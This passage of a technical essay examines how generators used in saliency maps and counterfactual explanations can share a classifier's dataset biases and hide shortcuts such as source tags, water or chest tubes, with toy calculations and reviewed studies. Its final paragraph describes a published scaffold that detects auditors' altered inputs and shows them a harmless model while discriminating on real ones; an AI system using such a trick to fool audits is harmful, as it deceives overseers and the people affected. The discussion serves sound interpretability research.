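Work on faces provides some evidence that generators pick up such links. Researchers can often find a direction in which to shift a GAN's input numbers so that a generated face smiles. *Distributionally Generative Augmentation for Fair Facial Attribute Classification* (2024) describes how, when the training data are biased, moving along this direction also changes attributes that merely accompany smiling. The direction itself may be partly responsible, since the researchers find it by fitting a simple classifier to the same biased data.

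*Breaking the Spurious Causality of Conditional Generation via Fairness Intervention* (2022) compares a biased classifier with a biased conditional GAN, which generates pictures of a requested class. The classifier tended to misclassify the kinds of picture that the GAN rarely generated, such as blond men. A face that was relatively easy to classify among generated blond men, at the 20th percentile of classification loss, was at about the 70th percentile among all generated blond faces. Wearing glasses had a similar spurious link with blond hair, but smiling did not. We would expect the result for men if both models had learned to associate blond hair with women. But the GAN may also generate rare faces badly, which would make them hard to classify for a different reason.

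Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, raise a related problem for their own method. They explain classifiers of celebrity faces with a GAN that redraws a face to have requested attributes, and both models learned from the same dataset, CelebA. They note that a generator trained on observed photographs is not guaranteed to change one attribute in isolation. For example, they say the GAN could plausibly add grey hair when asked only to make a face older, because the two go together in the photographs. If the request also specifies hair colour, training encourages the GAN to keep age and hair colour separate. That remedy works only for cues that somebody has thought of and labelled, so it would not have covered the source tag.

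*Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier* (Li and Xu, 2021) comes closer to measuring the effect on an explanation. Li and Xu trained classifiers on SmallNORB, a collection of photographs of toys, sampled so that an irrelevant attribute agreed with the class in 90% of pictures. They then used generators to change the irrelevant attribute in small steps and recorded how much the classifier's output changed at each step. Some generators were trained on balanced data and others on data as skewed as the classifier's.

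The output moved by an average of 0.06 per step with balanced generators but only 0.02 with skewed ones, so the classifiers' known bias showed up a third as strongly. The shared-bias argument predicts such a drop. Its size is uncertain because the results varied widely between settings, with a standard deviation as large as the mean in both cases. Changing the class attribute also moved the output less with skewed generators (0.03 instead of 0.05), so part of the drop may come from a general difference between the generators that is unrelated to the bias.

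Li and Xu also tested whether three methods could find the biased attribute without being told what it was. Their main score is how well the direction found by a method matches the biased attribute, minus how well it matches the class. When the generators changed from balanced to skewed, the scores of two existing methods fell from 0.05 to −0.01 and from −0.02 to −0.04, while that of Li and Xu's own method went from 0.12 to 0.11. Their method searches for changes that strongly affect the classifier's output and penalises overlap with the class, which may help it separate the biased attribute from the class even when the generator tends to combine them. The differences are small compared with the spread of about 0.2 between settings, so this is weak evidence that a good search method can find the bias even with a skewed generator.

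These generators drew complete pictures of toys, and the output was a direction of change instead of a saliency map, so the experiment does not show how often an inpainter would hide a cue in ordinary photographs. Li and Xu acknowledge that their method can find only attributes that the generator's data cover, and they consider this less serious if users can access the classifier's training data. Training the generator on those data would improve its coverage, but could also give it the same bias as the classifier.

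### How averaging hides the exceptions

In the tag example, the mean score is 0.95 because nineteen fills in twenty contain a tag and score 1, while the other has no tag and scores 0. Anyone who saw the fill without a tag beside its score would have good reason to suspect that the classifier relies on the tag, but a saliency map shows only the average.

The program also has to draw enough fills for the exception to appear. With four fills, the chance of getting at least one without a tag is $1 - 0.95^4$, or about 19%. Reaching a 95% chance takes 59 fills. Some methods draw only one fill for each hole, and an inpainter that always returns the most likely content would never leave the tag out, so there would be no variation to inspect. Chang and colleagues found that their autoencoder worked better when they used its average output than when they sampled from it. Using the average also removes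 variation between fills of the same hole.

Averaging over photographs has an even stronger effect. The 5% of horses without a tag score 0. If the program cuts out the empty corner of one of these pictures, the generator paints a tag there 95% of the time, and the mean score rises from 0 to 0.95. The corner's importance is −0.95, the largest value anywhere in the example. Averaged over all the horse photographs, the importance of the corner is

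$$0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.05 \times (-0.95) = 0.$$

A summary of the whole class would thus give the tag no importance, although the tag determines every decision. The bias is exposed only in the bias-conflicting images, which are few because the bias is strong. A user who examined the maps for untagged horses one by one would notice that filling in an empty corner made the classifier confidently label a previously rejected picture "horse".

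### Searching for the smallest region

Methods that look for a small sufficient region, as FIDO-CA does, can still reveal the shared bias when the cue is compact. Say the tag covers 1% of the picture and the horse 30%. Keeping the tag gives a score of 1, and keeping the horse gives 0.95. The tag gives a higher score with fewer pixels, so the search should select it whatever the penalty per pixel. The map then marks the tag, even though the generator is fully biased. The appendix to *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* includes a formula for a related method, which would also choose the tag because it picks the region of limited size whose score is closest to that of the whole picture.

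For methods that use generated fills, the problem in the appendix's horse example therefore arises when someone asks whether the horse is sufficient or when the method removes regions one at a time, but not when a search finds the smallest sufficient region.

The ship is harder to dismiss. Let the ship cover 10% of the picture and the water 60%, and suppose that keeping the ship gives a mean score of 0.95 because the generator nearly always paints water around it. If the search subtracts a penalty of $\lambda$ times the share of the picture kept, the two choices come to

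$$\text{ship: } 0.95 - 0.10\lambda, \qquad \text{water: } 1 - 0.60\lambda.$$

The method selects the ship whenever $\lambda$ is greater than 0.1. The same preference for small regions that exposed the tag now leads it to select the object instead of the cue that the classifier uses.

This comparison assumes that the search must keep all the water or none. A method that can keep any set of pixels might keep only a narrow strip of sea and let the generator fill in the rest. If the strip were smaller than the ship and the generator produced water from it as reliably as from the ship, the map would mark the strip and reveal the shortcut. A fragment of the ship might work just as well, because the generator could fill in both the ship and the sea from it. The result depends on which fragment the generator completes more reliably. The drawing in the appendix does not address this, because it starts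 with the ship already selected.

Searching for the smallest region whose removal lowers the score can also obscure the bias. In the tag example, the score is 0.95 with only the tag removed and 1 with only the horse removed. It falls to 0.5 only when both are removed, because the rest of the picture gives the generator no cue to draw a tag. MP2-G searches until the score reaches chance, so it would have to hide the horse as well as the tag. The resulting map would cover 31% of the picture, and the horse would account for 30 of those 31 percentage points. Most viewers would take it as a map of the horse with a stray mark in the corner.

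### Why the usual scores miss the failure

Researchers usually judge saliency maps by scores averaged over many pictures. The most common is localisation, which gives a map that highlights the ship the highest score whether the classifier uses the ship or the water. A map that correctly highlighted the water would probably count as an error. Generated fills therefore score better both when they remove real disturbances from the map and when they hide a real cue.

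Chang and colleagues used a related score to measure artefacts, meaning marks on the map that come from the method and not from the classifier. On 1,971 pictures, they measured the proportion of highlighted pixels outside the object's box. FIDO-CA had the lowest proportion, which they read as a sign of fewer artefacts. But their own fishing net example contradicts the assumption that marks outside the object are faults. They treat the highlighted net as evidence that the classifier uses context, yet the same pixels would count as artefacts under their score.

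Agarwal and Nguyen measured how much the class probability changed when they greyed out or inpainted a square outside the object, covering about 6% of the picture. Averaged over 1,000 photographs, the change was 0.09 for a grey square and 0.04 for an inpainted one. They attribute the difference to the unnatural look of the grey squares. In one photograph, of a nail, the probability began to fall while the grey square was still far from the nail.

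A bias shared by the inpainter and the classifier would produce the same numbers. The true effect of the surroundings may be 0.04, with the grey square adding a disturbance of 0.05. Or it may be 0.09, with the inpainter restoring enough of the context to hide 0.05 of it. A mixture is also possible. Both models had learned from ImageNet, so nothing in the set-up rules out a shared bias. Grey squares do disturb classifiers, as the freight car showed, and artefacts probably account for a good part of the gap, but the average cannot show how much. Finding out would require real photographs of the same objects in different surroundings.

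In the tag example, the tag keeps an importance of 0.05. On ordinary photographs, this would be hard to tell from the background, because inpainting a square outside the object changes the probability by 0.04 on average. On a perfectly clean map, the tag would be the only mark, and a program that rescales maps to use the full range of colours would make it bright.

A false map should be less likely to get a good deletion score, because the score records how the classifier responds as the highlighted pixels are removed. This holds for the simple classifier in the example when removed pixels are left blank. The classifier's score falls to 0 almost at once if the map marks the tag, but stays at 1 until the horse is gone if the map marks the horse. With a real classifier, greying out the background alone made the freight car's probability collapse, so a false map can also produce a rapid fall.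 Agarwal and Nguyen average their deletion scores over 2,000 pictures, about two for each of ImageNet's thousand classes, so a shortcut in a few classes would hardly affect the result.

Replacing the blank pixels with generated ones avoids the disturbance but brings back the shared bias. If the map marks the tag, removing it lowers the mean score only from 1 to 0.95, and the score reaches 0.5 only when the horse has gone too. If the map marks the horse, the score stays at 1 until the program also removes the tag. For most of the test, therefore, the true map, which marks the tag, beats the false one by only 0.05. Chang and colleagues used a pixel-replacement test of this kind, and they grant that it may favour FIDO-CA. Their other fills also gave good results, which makes an advantage limited to one GAN less likely. However, several fills could still reproduce the same bias, particularly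 for large cues that any of them can continue from nearby pixels.

The crop-based score on which FIDO-CA did best uses no fills. A crop of the horse would contain no tag, so the tag-only classifier would reject it and the false map would score badly. A false map of the ship would be harder to detect, because a rectangle around a ship usually contains some water. FIDO-CA's result is therefore mild evidence that its maps do not routinely leave out compact cues, but it provides little evidence about cues that surround the object.

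Realism scores tend to favour generators that reproduce the bias, because they typically compare generated pictures with real ones from the generator's dataset. In that dataset 95% of horses have a tag, so a generator that left the corner empty would score lower than one that repainted the tag. Kelly and colleagues similarly argue that a highly realistic medical image may obscure the specific evidence that the classifier used. Inspecting the fills is not a dependable safeguard either. Bjøru and colleagues checked by inspection that their GAN kept attributes separate. Such a check can catch grey hair on a face that was only supposed to age, but it can miss a repainted tag or a stretch of sea because these look as they should.

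*GRAIL* (2026), a method for time series (sequences of measurements), runs into a related problem with faithfulness scores. It compares replacements from a generator, which should look like real data, with cruder ones made by splicing. The paper warns that a more powerful generator can raise the measured faithfulness while weakening the contrast that makes the measurement meaningful. *GRAIL* therefore tests the generator directly, by checking whether real observations fall within the predicted ranges as often as they should. The errors ranged from 0.23 to 0.40, where 0 is a perfect fit, and the poor fit occurred on the kinds of data where the explanations scored as most faithful.

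That check detects a generator that models its data badly, but detecting shared bias requires a different check. The generator in the tag example paints tags on exactly 95% of horses, so it would pass any comparison with held-out photographs from the same collection. It would fail only when compared with photographs in which tags and horses occur independently.

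## What can go wrong when a model rebuilds or edits the whole image?

An inpainter changes only the masked region, so the classifier still receives the photograph's original pixels everywhere else. When a generator redraws the whole image, the result also depends on how it draws the regions that nobody meant to change.

### Latent Shift

Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, explain chest X-ray classifiers with an autoencoder. They train the autoencoder separately, so it works with any classifier that has a usable gradient. Their method, Latent Shift, has five steps:

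1. The encoder $E$ compresses the X-ray $x$ into a code $z = E(x)$.
2. The decoder $D$ rebuilds an image from the code, and the classifier $f$ scores it. A program then calculates the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the code would raise the score fastest.
3. The program moves the code along that direction by an amount $\lambda$.
4. The decoder draws a new image from the shifted code. In symbols,
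$$z_\lambda = z + \lambda \frac{\partial f(D(z))}{\partial z}, \qquad x'_\lambda = D(z_\lambda).$$
5. The program repeats this for a range of $\lambda$, subtracts the unshifted reconstruction from each new image, and keeps the largest absolute difference at every pixel. These differences form the saliency map.

Positive values of $\lambda$ exaggerate whatever raised the score, and negative values remove it. The team set the range so that the prediction fell by 30% at one end and rose by 5% at the other, because diseases were easiest to see as they disappeared. The images make a short animation when played in order.

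The program changes the image through the decoder because moving the pixels directly along the classifier's gradient would usually produce an adversarial example, an image that changes the output through alterations too faint for people to see. The decoder can produce only images that look roughly like X-rays, so the changes become visible.

But the decoder also shapes the map. Let $J$ be the matrix that records how much each pixel changes when each number in the code changes. By the chain rule, a small shift alters the image by approximately

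$$x'_\lambda - D(z) \approx \lambda\, J J^{\top} \nabla f,$$

where $\nabla f$ is the classifier's gradient with respect to the pixels. The classifier enters this formula once and the decoder twice.

Suppose one number in the code controls both a collapsed lung and the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it, because the two usually appeared together in training. Raising this number by 1 changes the edge of the lung by 2 units of brightness and the tube by 1. The classifier responds only to the tube, and its score rises by 0.5 for each unit. The gradient for the code is therefore 0.5, and a shift with $\lambda = -2$ lowers the number by 1. The map then marks the lung's edge twice as strongly as the tube, although the classifier ignores the lung.

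Cohen, Brooks and colleagues used a setup in which such a shared bias could arise. Their autoencoder was trained on four collections of X-rays (NIH, PadChest, RSNA and MIMIC-CXR). Of their three classifiers, XRV-all was trained on seven collections, including those four, and a second was trained on MIMIC-CXR alone. The third, from the company JF Healthcare, was trained on CheXpert, which was not part of the autoencoder's training data.

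The overlap made little visible difference to how well the maps matched areas experts had marked. For enlarged hearts, Latent Shift's intersection over union was 0.33 with XRV-all and 0.35 with JF Healthcare's classifier. This measure divides the area two regions share by the total area they cover, so 1 is a perfect match. The scores are weak evidence about shared bias because intersection over union, like localisation error, does not test what the classifier uses. Separate collections can also contain the same link, since hospitals everywhere treat collapsed lungs with tubes.

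The size of the code (the bottleneck) also affected the maps. With a large code, the shift produced scattered spots that did not clearly alter the disease. With a smaller one, the whole heart grew or shrank. If the code was too small, the autoencoder left out the ribs. The team settled on a code of 4,608 numbers. They report that maps from larger codes matched the experts' areas better even though the animations looked worse, but their appendix shows no strong trend across ten X-rays. Late in training, the reconstructions became more exact, but the maps matched the experts' areas less well. The classifier was the same throughout, so these differences came from the autoencoder.

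### Pneumothorax and the reader study

The strangest result was for pneumothorax, in which air around the lung makes it collapse. XRV-all had an AUC of 0.78, meaning it scored a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it 78% of the time. Yet its maps overlapped with the experts' masks by only 0.01 to 0.03.

The autoencoder probably did not cause this, because three older methods that use the classifier's gradient without any generator scored in the same range as Latent Shift. Cohen, Brooks and colleagues consider several explanations: the classifier may use a spurious feature or another disease, the masks may be wrong, or the 224 × 224 pixel input may be too coarse to show the thin edge of a collapsed lung. Small masks also lower the score. If a mask covers 4% of the picture, a random map of the same size would have an overlap score of about 0.02, so the maps may have done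 no better than chance.

The team then asked two radiologists, with 2 and 12 years of experience, to judge 240 X-rays. XRV-all had predicted a disease in every one, and half of the predictions were wrong. The radiologists saw each case twice, once with the three gradient maps and once with Latent Shift's map and animation. They rated their confidence in the prediction from 1 to 5.

Latent Shift raised confidence in correct predictions by 0.15 points on average (p = 0.01). It raised confidence in false predictions by 0.04 points, but this increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.57). A useful explanation should have lowered confidence in false predictions, and the team acknowledges a concern about overconfidence.

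The two changes are also hard to tell apart. Their standard deviations were 0.95 and 1.06, and each average covers about 240 pairs of ratings. If those pairs were independent, the difference of 0.11 would have a standard error of about 0.09. The study therefore gives little evidence that Latent Shift helped the radiologists separate true predictions from false ones.

*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), a short paper on the same study, reports a better result for masses. Confidence rose by 0.25 on correct predictions and fell by 0.15 on false ones. The classifier sometimes mistook a port (a device implanted under the skin to deliver drugs) for a mass, and the animation made the mistake obvious by showing the port shrinking. Masses had the best result of six conditions, each with only 40 X-rays, so the figures are suggestive at most. But the port example shows that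 a whole-image method can expose a shortcut when the autoencoder can draw and change the cue.

The evidence about chest tubes is weaker. One radiologist was sure that the classifier "sometimes predicts pneumothorax just because there is a chest tube", and added that both kinds of explanation highlighted the wrong pixels for pneumothorax. Nobody in the study tested the claim about tubes by removing them and measuring the scores.

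### Steering a diffusion model with a classifier

Newer methods mostly replace the autoencoder with a diffusion model. The diffusion model starts from a noised copy of the photograph, and the classifier's gradient steers the denoising towards a chosen class. The diffusion model's *prior*, its learned estimate of which images are likely, keeps the result realistic.

The two combine through Bayes' rule. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, write the direction of each step as

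$$\nabla \log p(x \mid y) = \nabla \log p(x) + \nabla \log p(y \mid x).$$

The first term on the right comes from the generator and points towards more likely images. The second comes from the classifier and points towards images with a higher score for class $y$.

Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, add a term that keeps the new image close to the original. Their method, DVCE, uses a process of 200 steps and starts halfway, with the photograph only partly covered by noise. Before the authors rescale the gradients, the centre of each step is

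$$\mu_t = \mu_G + \Sigma_G \nabla\left[C_c \log f_y(\hat{x}_0) - C_d\, d(x, \hat{x}_0)\right].$$

Here $\mu_G$ is the generator's default next step and $\Sigma_G$ its spread, $f_y$ is the classifier's probability for the target class, and $d$ is the distance from the original $x$. The constants $C_c$ and $C_d$ set the strength of the classifier and distance terms. Ordinary classifiers do not work on noisy images, so the classifier scores $\hat{x}_0$, the generator's estimate of the finished image. The generator therefore supplies both the default step and the image that the classifier scores.

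DiME, an earlier method, finishes denoising before it calculates each gradient, so it needs about 1,800 steps per image. ACE first makes an adversarial example, then uses the diffusion model to turn the faint changes into visible ones.

Augustin and colleagues chose a generator trained without class labels so that all class features would come from the classifier. This removes one source of confusion, but such a generator still learns which things appear together in images, such as ship hulls and water.

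DVCE also needs a third model, because ordinary classifiers have noisy gradients and steering with them alone hardly changed the image. Augustin and colleagues add a second classifier, trained to withstand adversarial examples, whose gradients produce meaningful changes. They steer with this robust model's gradient, but if it points more than a fixed angle away from the gradient of the classifier under study, they rotate it to within that angle.

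They point out that, with a limit below 90 degrees, the resulting direction always raises the score of the classifier under study. This is true for small steps, but many different changes would raise the score, and the robust model helps determine which one appears. If the limit were 60 degrees, a step of length 1 would have a component of 0.5 along the studied classifier's gradient and a component of 0.87 at right angles to it, in a direction set by the robust model.

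*Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) compared the two gradients across 100 images and 100 time steps and found that 97.73% of the pairs were more than 60 degrees apart. The paper concludes that DVCE's changes can't be attributed to the studied classifier alone. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) supports this with an extreme case, in which the robust model still steered the images in meaningful directions when paired with a random classifier whose gradients were meaningless.

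### When cue and object change together

Whole-image editing can go wrong in three ways. In the first, which is the most similar to the case of the repainted source tag, the generator changes the cue and the object together, and the viewer concludes that the classifier is responding to the object.

Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) describe this problem in *RadEdit*. They trained a diffusion model on several collections of chest X-rays and used text prompts to edit the images. They warn that a prompt to remove a pneumothorax may also remove the chest tube, because the two usually appear together in the training data. They saw signs of this with LANCE, an existing editing method that uses a prompt but no mask. If a classifier stopped reporting pneumothorax after such an edit, an observer would naturally attribute the change to the removal of the pneumothorax, even if the classifier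 had used only the tube.

A classifier can steer a generator into the same error. The classifier in the earlier example relies only on the tag, so removing the tag from a picture of a horse is enough to change the output to "not a horse". But only 5% of the untagged pictures in that collection show a horse, so a generator that followed Bayes' rule exactly, and wasn't constrained to stay close to the original, would draw a picture without a horse 95% of the time.

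The distance term helps if the cue is small. Suppose the tag covers 1% of the picture and the horse 30%, and the penalty is $C$ times the share of the picture that changes. The odds of keeping the horse are then

$$\frac{0.05}{0.95}\, e^{0.30\,C},$$

which pass even once $C$ reaches about 10. A ship that covers 10% of its picture is easier to lose. With the same frequencies for ships and water, the penalty would have to reach about 29 before the generator was more likely than not to leave the ship in place when it removed the sea.

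Sobieski and colleagues show an example in which a recent method edited a photograph of a jay so that the classifier labelled it as a bulbul, another bird. The edit changed the bird's head and feathers, but also the texture of the branch and the copyright caption. The caption might matter, as the source tag did, but we can't tell from the edited image because all these features changed at once.

### When the generator cannot draw the cue

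A generator can also hide a shortcut if it cannot draw the cue. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau and colleagues (2019) compared photographs of churches with the output of a GAN trained on them. They labelled the pixels in both sets by kind of object and found that the GAN had left out people, cars and fences. They also searched for the GAN's closest reconstruction of individual photographs. One reconstruction lacked a person and another lacked a fence. The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) summarises the finding as a tendency to leave out whole classes of object instead of drawing them badly.

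Such gaps are hard to notice because the images can look excellent on average. Suppose a church classifier relied on parked cars, and this GAN were used to explain it. No change to the GAN's input would add or remove a car, so the search would have to change something that affects the score less, such as the shape of the roof. The counterfactual image would then show a feature the classifier responds to, but not the main one.

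These GANs are old, and newer generators probably omit less, but any model that compresses the picture can still lose small details. Cohen, Brooks and colleagues warn that their method fails if the decoder cannot represent the features the classifier uses, and the missing ribs show how that can happen. The letters and markers on an X-ray are even smaller. Pérez-García and colleagues give the example of a COVID-19 classifier that relied on such markers, so losing one could matter. Losing a marker can also lower the classifier's score before any shift begins, which would at least be a warning sign.

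### When the generator adds something of its own

In the third failure, the generator adds or removes features independently of the classifier's gradient, and the viewer mistakes these changes for evidence of the classifier's reasoning.

Before diffusion models were common, *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (Cohen, Luck and Honari, 2018) described the underlying problem in models that convert one kind of medical scan into another. These models learn to make their output as a whole resemble a target collection of scans. If that collection contains too many sick patients, the model can add signs of disease to a healthy person's scan, and if it contains too few, the model can remove real signs of disease. The paper recommends that doctors not interpret the converted images directly.

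The study did not test explanations of a classifier, so it is a warning about generators and not a measurement of explanations. The Latent Shift paper, also with Joseph Paul Cohen as first author, cites the study for a more hopeful reason. It presents a network's ability to invent features as what makes exaggerated images possible, if someone can control that ability.

*Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (2023) found that when an ordinary classifier steered a diffusion model to add diabetic eye disease to images of healthy retinas, the lesions were hardly noticeable. Yet the model did remove lesions from images of diseased retinas with the same classifier. The classifier's gradient may be stronger in that direction. But if it is weak in both, the generator must be responsible for much of the removal, perhaps because it treats smooth,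 healthy tissue as more likely. A viewer who saw every lesion disappear could then overestimate how many of them the classifier had used.

### Separating the classifier's part from the generator's

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 object that existing methods mix the two contributions. *Back to the Feature* (Wang, Che and colleagues, 2025) criticises DVCE's robust model for the reason already given. It also criticises a later method that starts from a text prompt naming the target class. Given the word "ship", a text-to-image model would tend to add water whether or not the classifier relied on water. *FiRe* (2026) also notes that text-guided methods depend on information from outside the classifier.

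Wang and colleagues explain video classifiers without either aid. They first search for starting noise from which a video generator reproduces something close to the original clip. They then search for noise that produces a clip the classifier assigns to the target class, using the classifier's error and a term that preserves the clip's visual style. One classifier they explained, which recognises emotions, had a robust accuracy of 0%, so the method does not need a robust classifier.

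They argue that this makes the explanations faithful, because only the classifier guides the search. But this argument doesn't address the generator's prior. They fine-tuned their generators on videos from the same domain as the classifiers, and a generator fine-tuned this way could still change a cue and an action together.

Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Looking in the Mirror* that outside encoders and generators do not account for the classifier's decision boundary, the line at which its answer changes. They take the classifier's internal features for an image and move them straight across that boundary, which requires no generator. But people cannot read a list of features, so the team trains a network to turn the new features into an image. This network learns from real photographs what such features should look like, so it could add a correlated object that the features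 do not encode.

Oueslati and colleagues go further and build a classifier into the diffusion model. The classifier predicts named concepts, and a user can switch a concept on or off and watch the image change. This suits someone designing a new system, but it does not explain a separate classifier already in use.

In *CounterFlow*, Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026) train a single model to turn a picture of any class into one of any other. They sort the training pictures by the label the classifier gives them, pair each picture with a similar one from the target class, and teach the model to turn the first into the second. An extra term rewards a change in the classifier's answer. The training therefore favours every typical difference between the paired pictures, whether or not the classifier uses it. If the pictures labelled "ship" contain both hulls and water, the model will learn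 to add both. The method is fast and its images look realistic, but neither speed nor realism shows whether the classifier needed the hulls or the water.

Some researchers drop either the generator or the classifier. Kelly and colleagues drop the generator and copy pixel values from a similar picture, using those that mattered to the classifier there. *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) also avoids generating images, partly because of generators' biases, and edits the picture's numerical representation instead. *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) drops the classifier. Its method compares a collection of healthy scans with a collection of diseased ones and swaps only what differs. The paper presents the method's independence from the classifier's shortcuts as an advantage. That makes sense for studying a disease, but someone auditing a classifier needs to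 find those shortcuts.

### Restricting the edit to a region

Sobieski and colleagues respond to the jay example by letting their classifier-guided inpainter change only a chosen region. Editing only the jay's head and, separately, only its body gives two explanations of what could make the classifier label the bird a bulbul.

Simply combining an inpainter with a classifier worked badly. The team improved the method with four adjustments, including smoothing the classifier's gradient and starting from a partly noised version of the original content. On about 2,000 pictures, these adjustments lowered the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much two sets of images differ, from 46.4 to 16.1.

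In the main comparison, which turned zebras into sorrel horses and back, one version of the method had an FID of 8.0, compared with 33.1 for DVCE (lower is more realistic). It changed the classifier's answer in 94.7% of cases, compared with 57.8% for DVCE. Its images were probably more realistic partly because it altered only a tenth of each picture and copied the rest.

Sobieski and colleagues say that a user can now state with certainty which part of the image caused the new prediction. This is correct for the pixels, because nothing outside the region changed, so a repainted tag elsewhere can't be the cause. The tag-only classifier also becomes easy to expose, because changing the corner would alter its answer but no natural-looking change to the horse would.

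Under this rule, the generator can still change several things at once inside a region. Also, editing a region may change the classifier's answer even if that region did not produce the original answer. The method changed the answer in nearly every case when it edited regions covering 10% to 30% of the picture, so a success by itself is weak evidence of what the classifier had relied on.

The choice of region also matters. The automatic version selects the cells with the highest values on a saliency map made from the classifier's gradients, so it depends on that map being right. Users can draw the region themselves, but they will only test the corner if they already suspect it. *FiRe* adds that a fixed region may not follow the evidence as it shifts during the edit. *MaskDiME* addresses this by using the classifier's gradients to move the region, so the user no longer controls it.

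*RadEdit* uses two masks for a related purpose. An "edit" mask marks where the prompt applies, and a "keep" mask marks what must stay. After each denoising step, the program restores the original content under the keep mask. Elsewhere, the generator may make small adjustments to avoid a visible seam. A user can then remove a pneumothorax and keep the chest tube. In one example, the classifier still reported pneumothorax after such an edit. This is much better evidence of reliance on the tube than the radiologist's suspicion about XRV-all, though it concerns a different classifier. The approach assumes that the cue and the disease mostly occupy separate parts of the image, so it would not help with a cue such as overall contrast.

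### Taking plausibility from the classifier itself

*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023) introduces ECCCo, a method that uses the classifier under study, rather than a separate model, to judge whether a counterfactual is typical of the target class.

ECCCo looks for counterfactuals that do well on two measures. The first comes from energy-based modelling, which uses a classifier's raw scores to measure how typical an input is of a class, as that classifier has learned the class. The second comes from conformal prediction, which turns the scores into a set of possible classes with a controlled error rate. A small set means that the classifier is confident.

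The paper claims that its method produces plausible counterfactuals if and only if the classifier itself has learned a realistic picture of the data. If so, an implausible counterfactual shows that the classifier has not learned one. For the horse classifier that relies only on the tag, such a method should produce a tag and no horse, whereas a biased diffusion model would probably draw both. The evidence for the claim is experimental, and the paper acknowledges that the scope of its tests limits how far the results generalise.

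Photographs are hard for this approach. Augustin and colleagues found that when an ordinary ImageNet classifier is the only guide for the edits, it produces changes that people can barely see. A method that adds no outside knowledge of natural images may faithfully return such changes, but a viewer could learn little from them.

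## Should an explanation keep to realistic inputs at all?

Most of the methods described so far use a generator to give the classifier realistic pictures. Some researchers think this is the wrong aim. They would fill a hole with content unrelated to the visible part of the picture, even if the result looks odd, because a realistic fill brings back the correlations in the data. The argument mostly concerns Shapley values. It developed more around tables of figures, such as loan applications, than around photographs, but it applies to both.

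### Two ways to draw what is missing

As in the earlier tag example, Shapley values average what each region of a picture adds to the score over every order of revealing the regions. The columns of a table can take the place of the regions. Let $v(S)$ be the average score when only the regions in the set $S$ are visible. With $n$ regions in all, region $i$ gets

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right].$$

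The bracket is the amount region $i$ adds to the score once the regions in $S$ are visible, and the fraction is the share of all orderings of the regions in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$. The values add up to the score for the full picture minus the average score with nothing visible.

The formula does not settle how to calculate $v(S)$ for a classifier that needs a full picture. A *conditional* fill is the ideal that inpainters approximate, drawn from pictures that agree with the visible regions. A *marginal* fill draws them from the whole collection, whatever is visible. If $x_S$ is the visible part and $X_H$ the random content of the hidden part, then

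$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_H) \mid X_S = x_S], \qquad v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_H)].$$

For a marginal fill, a program can paste in the same region of a randomly chosen photograph.

For the tag-only classifier, the biased generator's conditional fills gave the tag 0.275 and the horse 0.225. With marginal fills, the pasted corner has a tag half the time, so the average score is 0.5 whether or not the horse is visible. The tag therefore gets 0.5 and the horse 0. The table adds an opposite classifier, which scores 1 for any horse and ignores tags.

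| What the classifier reads | Fill | Credit for the tag | Credit for the horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| only the tag | conditional | 0.275 | 0.225 |
| only the horse | conditional | 0.225 | 0.275 |
| only the tag | marginal | 0.5 | 0 |
| only the horse | marginal | 0 | 0.5 |

On a new collection without tags, one of these classifiers would recognise every horse and the other none, yet their conditional values differ by only 0.05.

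### The case for realistic inputs

Marginal fills also have a serious fault, because they run the classifier on inputs it never learned to handle. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, tested how much this matters, using artificial data with a known right answer. They generated 10,000 points of 20 numbers each. In a normal point, all 20 numbers lie close to the same value, either 0 or 1. In the 1% that are outliers, the first five numbers lie close to the other value. A standard outlier detector classified every point correctly. A good explanation should give the first five numbers the most credit.

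The marginal version got this wrong for a quarter of outliers when the data had little noise and for two-thirds when it had more. The conditional version made far fewer errors. Mixing numbers from a point near 0 with numbers from a point near 1 creates a new outlier, so the marginal fills themselves set off the detector. An outlier detector is an especially hard case, though, because it is designed to react to odd combinations. An image classifier may react less, but the reaction can still be large, as when the freight car's score collapsed after patches of background turned grey.

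Such reactions can also make the horse reappear in the explanation. Suppose the tag-only classifier halves its score whenever an image has a visible seam between two photographs. The score is then 0.5 when only the tag is kept and 0.25 when only the horse is kept. The tag's marginal value falls to 0.375 and the horse gets 0.125, a quarter of the credit, although the classifier still doesn't use the horse.

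A search worsens the problem because it can exploit unrealistic inputs. In the black-cat drawing from *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, for example, a program that looks for a small region with a high "cat" score could choose the cat-shaped outline simply because it scores high.

A marginal fill is less crude than the noise in that drawing, because it copies all the hidden pixels from a single real photograph. But it would not prevent the error, since a cat-shaped black patch on a random meadow still looks like a black cat.

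Explanation methods that rely on unrealistic inputs can also be deliberately deceived. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built a system that detects whether an input looks real or altered. It sends real-looking inputs to a classifier that decides by race or gender alone, and altered-looking ones to a classifier that uses a harmless feature. People receive discriminatory decisions, while an auditor who alters the inputs mostly gets an explanation of the harmless classifier.

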